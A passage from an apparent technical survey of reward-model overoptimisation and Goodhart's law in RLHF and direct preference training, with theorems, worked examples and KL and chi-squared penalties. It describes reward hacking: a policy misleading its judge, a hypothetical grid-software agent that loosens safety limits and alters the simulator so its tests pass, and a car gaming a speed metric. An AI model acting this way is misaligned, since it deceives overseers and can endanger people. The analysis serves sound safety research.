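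Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's law for reinforcement learning, $d(a-b\log d)$, fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. Each win rate comes from only 256 posts and has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the conclusion rests on the pattern across many runs rather than on any one peak. A smaller check with DPO and SLiC showed a similar trend on a different model (Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters) and a dataset of conversations.

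Runs with a light penalty often did best after a quarter of the epoch, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The decline began before the model had been trained on any comparison twice, so repetition did not cause it.

DPO and SLiC behaved much alike. IPO usually moved the model less far from the reference policy for the same $\beta$ and was less prone to overoptimisation. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter models moved much further from the reference policy than the larger models did. Their summaries were worse, and quality began to decline almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

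Longer answers explain only part of the problem. Earlier work had found that DPO exaggerates annotators' preference for length. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training, but its win rate still rose and then fell. The correction also lowered win rates at small divergences. In a separate analysis, length accounted for more of the variation in the implicit reward in small models and in runs held close to the reference policy. They hypothesise that a model relies on simple features such as length when it has little capacity or can't move far from the reference policy.

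The usual training statistics were of little use for detecting overoptimisation. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward in predicting preferences had almost no relation to the win rate. For IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both. The training loss was no more informative. A developer using reinforcement learning can compare a rising proxy reward with occasional human ratings. Direct preference training has no separate reward score to use in that comparison, so the developer has to judge the policy's outputs.

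A falling probability for the preferred responses is not a reliable warning either. The reference policy had learned to imitate those responses, so almost any movement away from it makes them less likely on average. Win rates improved as this probability began to fall, and declined only after it had fallen further.

### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss that too many policies can minimise. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, each with probability 1/3 under the reference policy. The data contain two comparisons between A and B, and each response won one. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B have equal probabilities, and the probability of C does not affect it. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 49.5%, 49.5% and 1% therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 0.5%, 0.5% and 99%.

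The KL-penalised objective would distinguish between the two policies. The first has a divergence of about 0.36 nats and the second about 1.04, while the reference policy has the same DPO loss and a divergence of 0. Reinforcement learning computes the penalty on the policy's own responses, so a shift towards C increases it. DPO's derivation uses the penalty, but DPO training never measures it. The derivation is valid when comparisons determine the relative reward of every response, but real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

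Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network to choose paths through a tree, using three demonstrations and a single comparison, to see where training moves probability. All three losses moved substantial probability to paths that were not in the data, and the probability of the paths in the data could fall sharply. Repeated DPO runs gave noisy and differing results, as expected if many solutions fit the data equally well.

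They also suggest a link with Q-learning. A language model chooses one token at a time, so its probabilities imply estimates of the value of each continuation, including those that no comparison covers. The implied value of a partial response is a soft maximum over these estimates, $\beta\log\sum e^{Q/\beta}$, which approaches the ordinary maximum as $\beta$ shrinks. A light penalty (small $\beta$) would then make the policy more vulnerable to overestimates, much as in offline reinforcement learning. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it separately.

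In these respects, direct preference training is more like learning from records in which some actions never appear than like route planning, where the records cover every road.

### When the reward model or the policy is misspecified

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that two-stage training and DPO have the same optimum if the reward models and the policies can express the same reward functions, the best policy is among those available, and optimisation is exact. Under these conditions, both methods fit the comparisons by maximum likelihood and differ only in notation.

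*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when the ideal conditions do not hold. It assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, and measures success by true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward models can express the true reward | Reward models cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policies can express the best policy** | both methods find it | DPO does at least as well |
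| **Policies cannot** | two-stage training does at least as well | either can win; they tie if both can express the same reward functions |

A family of policies with one adjustable number, $t$, shows how DPO can do worse than two-stage training. Let the probabilities of responses A, B and C be proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1, with $t=0$ for the reference policy. In an example from Shi and colleagues, A and B are equally good and C is worse; say their true rewards are 1, 1 and 0. Comparisons between A and C raise $t$ and comparisons between B and C lower it equally, so DPO leaves $t$ at 0 and the average true reward at 0.67. Two-stage training learns the three rewards and then looks for the best policy in the family. With $\beta=0.1$, that policy gives nearly all the probability to either A or B, and its average true reward is almost 1.

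DPO can make the policy worse than the reference policy even with unlimited, clean data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) uses the same family but gives A, B and C true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and supposes that nearly all comparisons are between A and C. With $\beta=1$, DPO fits those comparisons by setting $t=1$, which reduces the probability of B, the best response, from 33% to 9% and lowers the average true reward from 1 to 0.85. Two-stage training with an accurate reward model would set $t$ to about $-1$ and raise the average to 1.42. DPO's result depends on which pairs the developer collected. If most comparisons were between A and B, DPO would set $t=-1/2$ and the average would be 1.20.

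The reverse can happen when the reward model is restricted instead of the policy. Suppose the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model must score C exactly halfway between A and B. If A and B are worth 1 and C is worth 0, the reward model that best fits the comparisons gives all three the same score. Two-stage training then leaves the policy unchanged, while DPO finds the best policy.

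Optimising against a misspecified reward model leads to a bad policy, just as relying on a misspecified demand model leads to bad stock orders. In both cases, a method that avoids the faulty intermediate model does better.

The analogy no longer holds when the policy is misspecified. DPO then selects from a limited set of policies by how well they predict comparisons, and the best predictor may be a poor policy, whereas end-to-end training for the shop selects from its limited set of decisions by their past cost. Two-stage training searches the limited set of policies for high reward, so it has the advantage that end-to-end training had in the shop, but only while the reward model is accurate.

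Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response, to account for the parts of the true reward that the policy cannot express. A constraint keeps these numbers from changing which policy is best. They tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that initially scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject test. After training on general preference data, accuracy was 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in several subjects, including history and law. Training on comparisons built from the test's own subjects narrowed the gap between DPO and AuxDPO, which scored 46.6% and 52.0% respectively.

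Training DPO on new comparisons of the policy's own responses, called *online DPO*, can also help, but not always. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO beats two-stage training when the reward model and the policy are misspecified in the same way. They also give an example in which only the policy is misspecified and online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed for the purpose.

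### Which method needs fewer comparisons

The stochastic-dominance theorem for forecasting first does not show which method is better with limited data, because both use maximum likelihood. Shi and colleagues compare how complicated a function each method has to learn. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy chooses the first token before the rest exists, so it must account for how good the likely continuations are. The function the policy has to learn may therefore depend on many features, even if the true reward depends on only a few.

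They prove this for a task with two-token responses, where the first token's reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. Ignoring constants and minor terms, the squared error in the learned reward shrinks like $k\log d/n$ for a reward model that exploits this sparsity, and no faster than $d/n$ for DPO, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. With $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same error.

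That advantage depends on a method that directly limits the number of features used, which is hard to compute when there are many features. Shi and colleagues guarantee only an error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ for a practical substitute. Their lower bound for DPO applies once $n$ is around $d^2$, where the practical method's guarantee is weaker than $d/n$. The proof therefore shows that a large advantage is possible, but not that ordinary reward-model training achieves it.

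An earlier analysis by Nika and colleagues, as Shi and colleagues summarise it, is more mixed. It gives a statistical error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for two-stage training and $d/(\beta n)$ for DPO. DPO's error falls faster as the amount of data $n$ grows, but it rises as the penalty weight $\beta$ shrinks.

Small experiments by Shi and colleagues are consistent with the theory. Using a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, they found that two-stage training did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, and worse when they restricted the reward model instead. In another test, with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

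Swamy and colleagues found a similar advantage in summarisation, even though they tried to make the two methods as equal as possible. They started the reward model and policy from the same Pythia checkpoint and trained both on the same comparisons. For the two-stage method, they drew 25 summaries per post, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the policy on those pairs with the DPO loss. GPT-4o chose the resulting summaries 10 to 12 percentage points more often than those from ordinary DPO, and the gap was roughly constant across different amounts of data. A round of this training also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without any new human labels.

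The reward model cannot contain more information about preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, so something else must explain the improvement. Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. On their account, the reward model learns a simple rule that fits the comparisons, and the second stage is limited to policies that score well under such a rule. In support, they found that separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than implicit rewards did, and that reward models much smaller than the policy worked nearly as well as large ones in best-of-n sampling.

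They then tested two tasks in which judging should be about as hard as writing. When summaries were only two words long, the second stage improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. The second stage brought no improvement when the true reward was word overlap with a particular human summary, which a judge would need to know. Coverage could also explain the two-word result, because comparisons cover far more of the possible responses when responses are so short. It is harder for coverage to explain the word-overlap result, because those summaries were of normal length.

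## Why true reward falls instead of levelling off

Independent normal noise in a proxy reward slows the gains in true reward, and a shortage of comparisons limits them, but neither makes true reward fall. Yet the gold rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has some other distribution or something besides noise contributes. Later work attributes the fall mainly to errors that depend on the output and are largest on bad outputs that optimisation makes common.

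### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave *Goodhart's law* its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

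- *Regressional*: the measure is the goal plus noise, which leads to the optimiser's curse.
- *Extremal*: selection reaches cases unlike those in which the measure worked. The measure may have been too simple, like a straight line fitted to a slight curve, or the relationship itself may change. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows.
- *Causal*: someone raises the measure without affecting the goal, like a teacher who changes pupils' marks.
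- *Adversarial*: other people or systems exploit the measure for their own ends. In a story about colonial India, which may not be true, a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal error to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Bayes' rule can correct for regressional error, but extremal error is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range.

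Gao and colleagues expected extremal error to be the main cause of the fall in their experiments. If longer answers are always better in the training data, for example, a reward model may learn to favour length without limit. The researchers thought their models were too weak for adversarial behaviour. They did not test this diagnosis, and unusual noise remained a possible explanation. Four years later, the policy that learned to mislead its gold judge came much closer to adversarial behaviour.

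### Heavy-tailed noise

Whether a very high score reflects a large true reward or a large error depends on how quickly large values of each become rare.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the tail of the error distribution can determine whether true reward levels off or falls. Suppose true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, errors are independent of them, and each output's score is its true reward plus its error. If a developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold $m$, an output with true reward $g$ passes when its error exceeds $m-g$.

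If errors are exponential with a mean of 0.1, the chance that an output with true reward $g$ passes is proportional to $e^{10g}$ for every threshold above 1. Raising the threshold beyond 1 therefore doesn't change the mix of outputs that pass, so their average true reward stays at 0.90.

Suppose that the chance of an error above $x$ is proportional to $x^{-2.5}$, apart from very small errors. At a threshold of 2, an output worth 1 is 5.7 times as likely to pass as an output worth 0. At a threshold of 10, it is only 1.3 times as likely, because either output needs a large error to pass. The average true reward falls from 0.88 at a threshold of 1.1 to 0.64 at 2 and 0.52 at 10. As the threshold rises further, it approaches 0.5, the average without selection.

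Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that $e^{ax}P(X>x)\to\infty$ for every $a>0$.

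The proof raises the total probability of all outputs scoring above $t$ to $c/t$ and scales down the rest. This adds at least about $c$ to the average score, and for large $t$ the divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(X>t)}.$$

With heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero.

For example, suppose the score $X$ satisfies $P(X>t)=t^{-3}$ for $t\ge1$, so that outputs scoring above $t$ average $1.5t$. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 to 1% adds about 15 to the average score and takes 0.15 nats of KL divergence. Raising the probability of scores above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds about 15 but takes 0.0003 nats. If scores were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a gain of 15 would take at least 112 nats.

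If the true reward is light-tailed, a small divergence from the starting policy can hardly change its average, so nearly all of the gain in proxy reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the true reward ends up near its starting level rather than far below it.

If the true reward $R$ and the error $\varepsilon$ are independent and light-tailed, and $R$ has no upper limit, the average true reward of the best policy still grows without limit as the penalty $\beta$ shrinks. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies each output's probability by $e^{R/\beta}e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$. Because $R$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent, the second factor adds to the policy's divergence but leaves the distribution of true rewards unchanged.

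The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Its construction also fails if the reward function is bounded.

### Evidence against independent noise

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random sequences were harder to classify.

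Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for sequences to which the Starling reward model gave high scores. The best one was so improbable under Llama that using it for 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Selecting high-scoring ordinary responses would raise the average far more at the same divergence. The search gives no sign that heavy tails caused the decline in language models, but it covered a tiny part of the possible sequences and measured the tails of the scores rather than of the errors. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have differed.

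If the proxy's error is independent of true reward, keeping only outputs whose proxy reward reaches a threshold $m$ cannot lower average true reward below its starting level, whatever the error's distribution, because the chance that an output with true reward $R$ passes, $P(\varepsilon\ge m-R)$, cannot fall as $R$ rises. The same argument applies to best-of-n. But in Wang's experiments with school mathematics, training against a weak judge left the larger policy less accurate than it was at the start, which independent errors in the judge would not explain.

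Some of the theorems by Kwa and colleagues assume that error and true reward are independent, but they write that this assumption "seems to be violated in practice". They think dependence between the two probably explains why true reward fell in the earlier experiments.

### Errors that depend on the output

Write $\lambda=1/\beta$ for the strength of optimisation and $\pi_\lambda$ for the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. Differentiating its average true reward with respect to $\lambda$ gives

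$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\lambda}[R]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(R,\hat R)=\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(R)+\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(R,\varepsilon).$$

The covariance between proxy and true reward is calculated over the outputs of the current policy, not the reference policy. True reward starts to fall when the proxy's errors are large enough that the worse of these outputs tend to score higher. A proxy can therefore be well correlated with true reward at the start of optimisation and negatively correlated later.

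*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example with five outputs and two proxies, A and B. The last two rows show where optimising against proxy A moves the probability.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Proxy A | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Proxy B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Probability at the start | 50% | 30% | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
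| Probability under A, $\lambda=6$ | 1% | 13% | 55% | 25% | 6% |
| Probability under A, $\lambda=20$ | 0% | 0% | 20% | 47% | 33% |

Under proxy A, the average true reward is 0.31 at the start, peaks near 0.67 at about $\lambda=6$ and falls to 0.40 at $\lambda=20$. The average proxy reward at the same three points rises from 0.30 to 0.79 and then to 0.92. At first, optimisation mostly takes probability from the worthless output a, and much of it goes to c, the best output. Once a has almost none left, further gains in proxy reward have to come from moving probability from c to the overrated outputs d and e. With unlimited optimisation, the policy always gives e, and the true reward is 0.10.

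Best-of-n follows a similar course. True reward peaks at 0.68 when $n=8$ and falls to an average of 0.29 when $n=100$, slightly worse than a single random sample.

Each proxy's largest error is 0.9. Proxy A makes this error on output e, which is initially very rare, and proxy B makes it on output a, which makes up half of all outputs. Optimising for proxy B therefore lowers true reward from the start. Choosing whichever of two samples proxy B scores higher reduces true reward from 0.31 to 0.18.

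Where the error lies also determines whether ordinary testing reveals it. On outputs from the reference policy, proxy B has an average squared error of about 0.41, while proxy A's is 0.016. A developer would probably reject B, but A would look accurate and would at first improve the outputs. Reward models resemble proxy A because developers train and test them mostly on ordinary responses, and optimisation then makes unusual responses common.

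Distance from the reference policy does not show where the proxy's errors are. In another example from the paper, three worthless outputs are equally likely, and the proxy wrongly gives one of them a score of 1. Cutting that output's probability to 15% moves the policy 0.28 nats from the reference and reduces the optimism gap from 0.33 to 0.15. Raising its probability to 40% moves the policy only 0.013 nats but increases the gap.

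### Errors that average zero

Even errors that are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward can cause a decline. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact when the true reward is above 1 or below −1, and has normal noise with standard deviation 2 in between. As the threshold for keeping an output rises, average true reward climbs to about 0.74 near a threshold of 1, then drops to about 0.31 near 3.5. Very good outputs are rare and have no noise to help them, so noisy mediocre ones crowd them out. (The paper gives 0 as the limit for very high thresholds, but true reward eventually creeps back up towards 1.)

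El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case in which true reward falls without limit. The errors again average zero at every level of true reward, and their variance is constant, but their tails are slightly heavier on worse outputs. Extreme scores therefore come mostly from very bad outputs. A test that measured only the mean and variance of the errors would not detect the problem.

Dependence does not always lead to a fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, consider a true reward and an error that are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. Among outputs scoring above a high threshold $m$, true reward averages about

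$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

This rises with $m$ whenever $a+c>0$. If $a+c$ is negative, the proxy was negatively correlated with true reward from the start. Jointly normal errors can therefore make a proxy useless or harmful, but they cannot produce a rise followed by a fall.

In their second case, true reward is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, and low-value outputs tend to have the largest errors. Selecting outputs that score above 100 reduces average true reward to about 0.01 when the chance of an error above $x$ shrinks like $1/x$, and to about 0.0001 when it shrinks like $1/x^2$. The lighter tail does more damage here because an error of the same size implies an even worse output. So when errors depend on true reward, the weight of the tails doesn't reliably predict the damage.

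### Many decisions in sequence

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the decline geometrically for tasks with many steps. A policy's *occupancy measure*, $\eta$, lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that action in that state and adding the results gives the policy's expected total reward, $\eta\cdot R$.

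The possible lists form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces. It has faces because no action can have a negative frequency. Total true reward increases steadily in one fixed direction through this solid, and a proxy reward increases in a somewhat different direction. Optimisation that starts inside the solid first moves straight in the proxy's direction. True reward rises too if the two directions are less than 90° apart. When the path meets a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower true reward.

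A two-dimensional example shows both stages. Let a policy's horizontal position $u$ be its true reward, let $v$ be its vertical position, and let the proxy be $0.6u+0.8v$. The directions in which true reward and the proxy increase fastest are 53° apart. Policies must satisfy $u+0.5v\le1$ and $v\le1.6$. Optimising the proxy from $(0,0)$ moves the policy to $(0.6,0.8)$, where it meets the first limit, and then along that edge to $(0.2,1.6)$. The proxy rises from 0 to 1.0 and then to 1.4, while true reward rises from 0 to 0.6 and then falls to 0.2. In the five-output example, the path turns similarly when the probability of output a is close to zero.

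Karwowski and colleagues tested random pairs of true and proxy rewards in small grid worlds, decision trees and random environments. True reward rose at first and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, though the frequency in real applications could be quite different. The researchers computed the policies directly from known rewards and environments, so the result shows that the decline can happen without a neural network or noisy training.

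Their stopping rule assumes that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most some known $\theta$. The developer stops at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{\hat J(\pi_{i+1})-\hat J(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\|}<\sin\theta\;\|\hat R\|,$$

where $\hat J$ is the expected total proxy reward and $\hat R$ is the proxy's direction within the solid. The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance moved. If the next move is at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy, this gain is $\cos\varphi\,\|\hat R\|$. Some true reward within $\theta$ of the proxy would fall if $\varphi+\theta$ exceeded 90°, which is the same as $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$. In the flat example, $\sin\theta=0.8$ and the gain per unit drops from 1 to 0.45 at the edge, so the rule stops at the peak. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round.)

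The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving. The average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44% across environments. A developer also needs a reliable limit on the angle, and if the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Large outcome spaces

How far true reward can fall depends on what a system can do. Marklund and colleagues compare two robots. One is controlled by a random neural network and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is vastly capable and maximises a random reward function, so it might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The researchers call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two results.

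Their main theorem gives the minimum information that a proxy must contain about the true reward to keep such a capable system above the threshold $V^\dagger$:

$$I(R;\hat R)\;\ge\;\frac1p\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

$\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ is a coin toss that comes up heads with probability $q$. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward from maximising the best objective chosen without any information. The divergence is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, and $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which the system could bring about any particular outcome. If $p$ is tiny, the system can't bring about most safe outcomes in any given environment, so the proxy has to identify about $1/p$ safe outcomes.

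One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward rises when there are fewer outages and when the software passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This could cause a catastrophic blackout. A designer could forbid each of these tricks after noticing it, but could not list every possible trick in advance.

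The main theorem does not allow for generalisation, but Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes form known groups, with the same reward within each group, and $p$ becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that $p$ stays about as small, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. But if one broad group of safe outcomes, such as "the grid keeps running much as before", is almost always reachable, $p$ is close to 1. The minimum in their simplest case would then fall from about nine million bits to about nine.

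## Penalties for moving away from the reference policy

In the five-output example, optimising proxy A caused harm through two outputs that the reference policy rarely produced. A penalty on distance from the reference policy discourages such outputs, but it does not correct the proxy's inflated scores. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that penalties of this kind only restrict the optimisation of the same faulty objective, and suppress real improvements along with false ones.

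The policies that exactly maximise the KL-penalised objective for different weights $\beta$ form a single path from the reference policy to the output with the highest proxy reward. Changing $\beta$ only moves the policy along this path. With proxy A, the highest true reward on the path is 0.67, so no choice of $\beta$ can do better.

### A KL penalty as early stopping

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size, using several weights for the KL penalty. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was about the same whatever the weight, but a penalty raised the proxy reward and so widened the gap between the two. A penalty also made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have done. The researchers switched the penalty off for all their other reinforcement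 learning runs.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Even their runs without a KL penalty had some restraint, because PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This limit slows the drift from the reference policy, and it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they do not know why.

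A penalty has a practical advantage over early stopping, since a penalised run settles at some distance from the reference policy without anyone monitoring it. But the developer has to choose the penalty's weight, and neither the proxy reward nor the KL divergence shows which weight is right.

### What chi-squared divergence measures

A different measure of distance leads to a different path. The *chi-squared divergence* for a given prompt is

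$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\big(\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\mathbb E_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]-1.$$

If a policy always gives a response that had a probability of 1% under the reference policy, its KL divergence from the reference policy is 4.6 nats and its chi-squared divergence is 99. If the response had a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence triples to 13.8 nats, while the chi-squared divergence rises to about a million.

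The reason to prefer the harsher measure is that it limits how much the proxy's error can grow. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error of each output, and let $\bar\varepsilon$ and $s$ be its mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. Moving to policy $\pi$ changes the average error by

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\varepsilon]-\bar\varepsilon=\sum_y\Big[\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\big(\varepsilon(y)-\bar\varepsilon\big)\Big]\left[\frac{\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}}\right]\le s\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

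The last step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. The squares of the first bracket add up to $s^2$, and the squares of the second add up to the chi-squared divergence.

No such limit exists for KL divergence. Suppose the proxy overrates one output in a million by 1,000 and is otherwise exact, so that $s=1$. Raising that output's probability to 1% increases the average error by 10 but adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence is about 100, and its square root equals the increase in average error. Heavy-tailed errors cause the same problem for KL divergence. KL divergence $D$ does give a limit of $B\sqrt{D/2}$ if all errors lie within a range of width $B$. But a developer can rarely know the largest error on outputs nobody has seen, whereas the typical error on ordinary outputs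 can be estimated from a sample.

The bound also explains how penalising the divergence can protect the policy. If the developer subtracts $\kappa\chi^2$ from the proxy reward, the penalised reward can overstate the true improvement by at most $s\sqrt{\chi^2}-\kappa\chi^2$, which never exceeds $s^2/(4\kappa)$ however far the policy moves.

For proxy A, $s$ is 0.126. The policy with the highest true reward on the KL path has a chi-squared divergence of 3.4, which limits the rise in its average error to 0.23. The actual rise is 0.13. Further along the path, where true reward has fallen to 0.40, the chi-squared divergence is 28, the limit is 0.66 and the actual rise is 0.53. The KL divergence increases only from 1.2 to 2.7 nats between the two policies.

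### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this bound into a training objective. They start from how designers choose proxies. For example, a traffic engineer might reward average speed because higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally. So they call a reward function a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. The two may differ by any amount elsewhere.

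They define *reward hacking* as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Overoptimisation starts earlier. With proxy A, a policy whose true reward has fallen from 0.67 to 0.40 is overoptimised, but it still earns more than the reference policy's 0.31. It becomes reward hacking only when further optimisation pushes its true reward below 0.31.

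Let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\hat R}$ be the standard deviations of true and proxy reward under the reference policy, and let $\Delta R$ and $\Delta\hat R$ be the policy's average gains over it. The main theorem is

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\frac{\Delta\hat R}{\sigma_{\hat R}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

To prove it, rescale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and treat the rescaled proxy minus $\rho$ times the rescaled true reward as the error. Its variance is $1+\rho^2-2\rho\cdot\rho=1-\rho^2$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz bound does the rest. Maximising the right-hand side is the same as maximising

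$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat R]-\kappa\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \kappa=\sigma_{\hat R}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

The theorem gives the weight of the penalty, which practitioners choose by trial and error in KL-penalised training. If the proxy is perfectly correlated with the true reward, no penalty is needed. The right-hand side of the theorem is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that maximises the right-hand side has at least as much true reward as the reference policy.

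Proxy A has a correlation of 0.93 with the true reward, which gives $\kappa\approx0.12$. The best policy under this objective outputs c with probability 73%, d with 23% and e with 4%, and never outputs a or b. Its true reward is 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the best KL penalty.

The weakness is in measuring $\rho$. Outputs d and e make up only 4% of what the reference policy produces, and on the other three outputs the proxy is almost perfectly correlated with true reward. A developer who rates 50 outputs has a 13% chance of seeing neither d nor e, and would then conclude that almost no penalty is needed. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any correlation below 1, there are problems in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy gets a positive guarantee.

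In tasks with many steps, the distance between two policies can be measured in different ways. RLHF usually compares the probabilities of actions in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the policies' occupancy measures, which also reflect how often each situation arises. Suppose one policy leaves a safe state with a probability of 1% per step and another with 2%. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is only 0.004 nats per step, but after 100 steps the chance of having left is 63% for the first policy and 87% for the second. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on action probabilities from a broad class, which includes both KL and chi-squared divergence, can guarantee that a higher penalised reward means a higher true reward. The two comparisons are equivalent when a language model gives a single response to a prompt, but they differ when it acts as an agent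 over many steps with tools or other people.

Nobody can compute occupancy measures directly in a large environment, so the researchers trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and derived the ratio of the occupancy measures from its output. They tested the penalties in five settings.

- *Traffic*: the proxy is average speed and the true reward is short journeys. Without a penalty, a controlled car stops on the slip road for good, so that traffic on the motorway can race past.
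- *Pandemic*: the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- *Insulin*: the policy doses a simulated patient with diabetes, and the proxy puts the price of insulin first.
- *Gridworld*: a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also pays it for standing where all the tomatoes look watered.
- *Language model*: the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion serves as the gold reward model.

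The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin. Higher is better throughout.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
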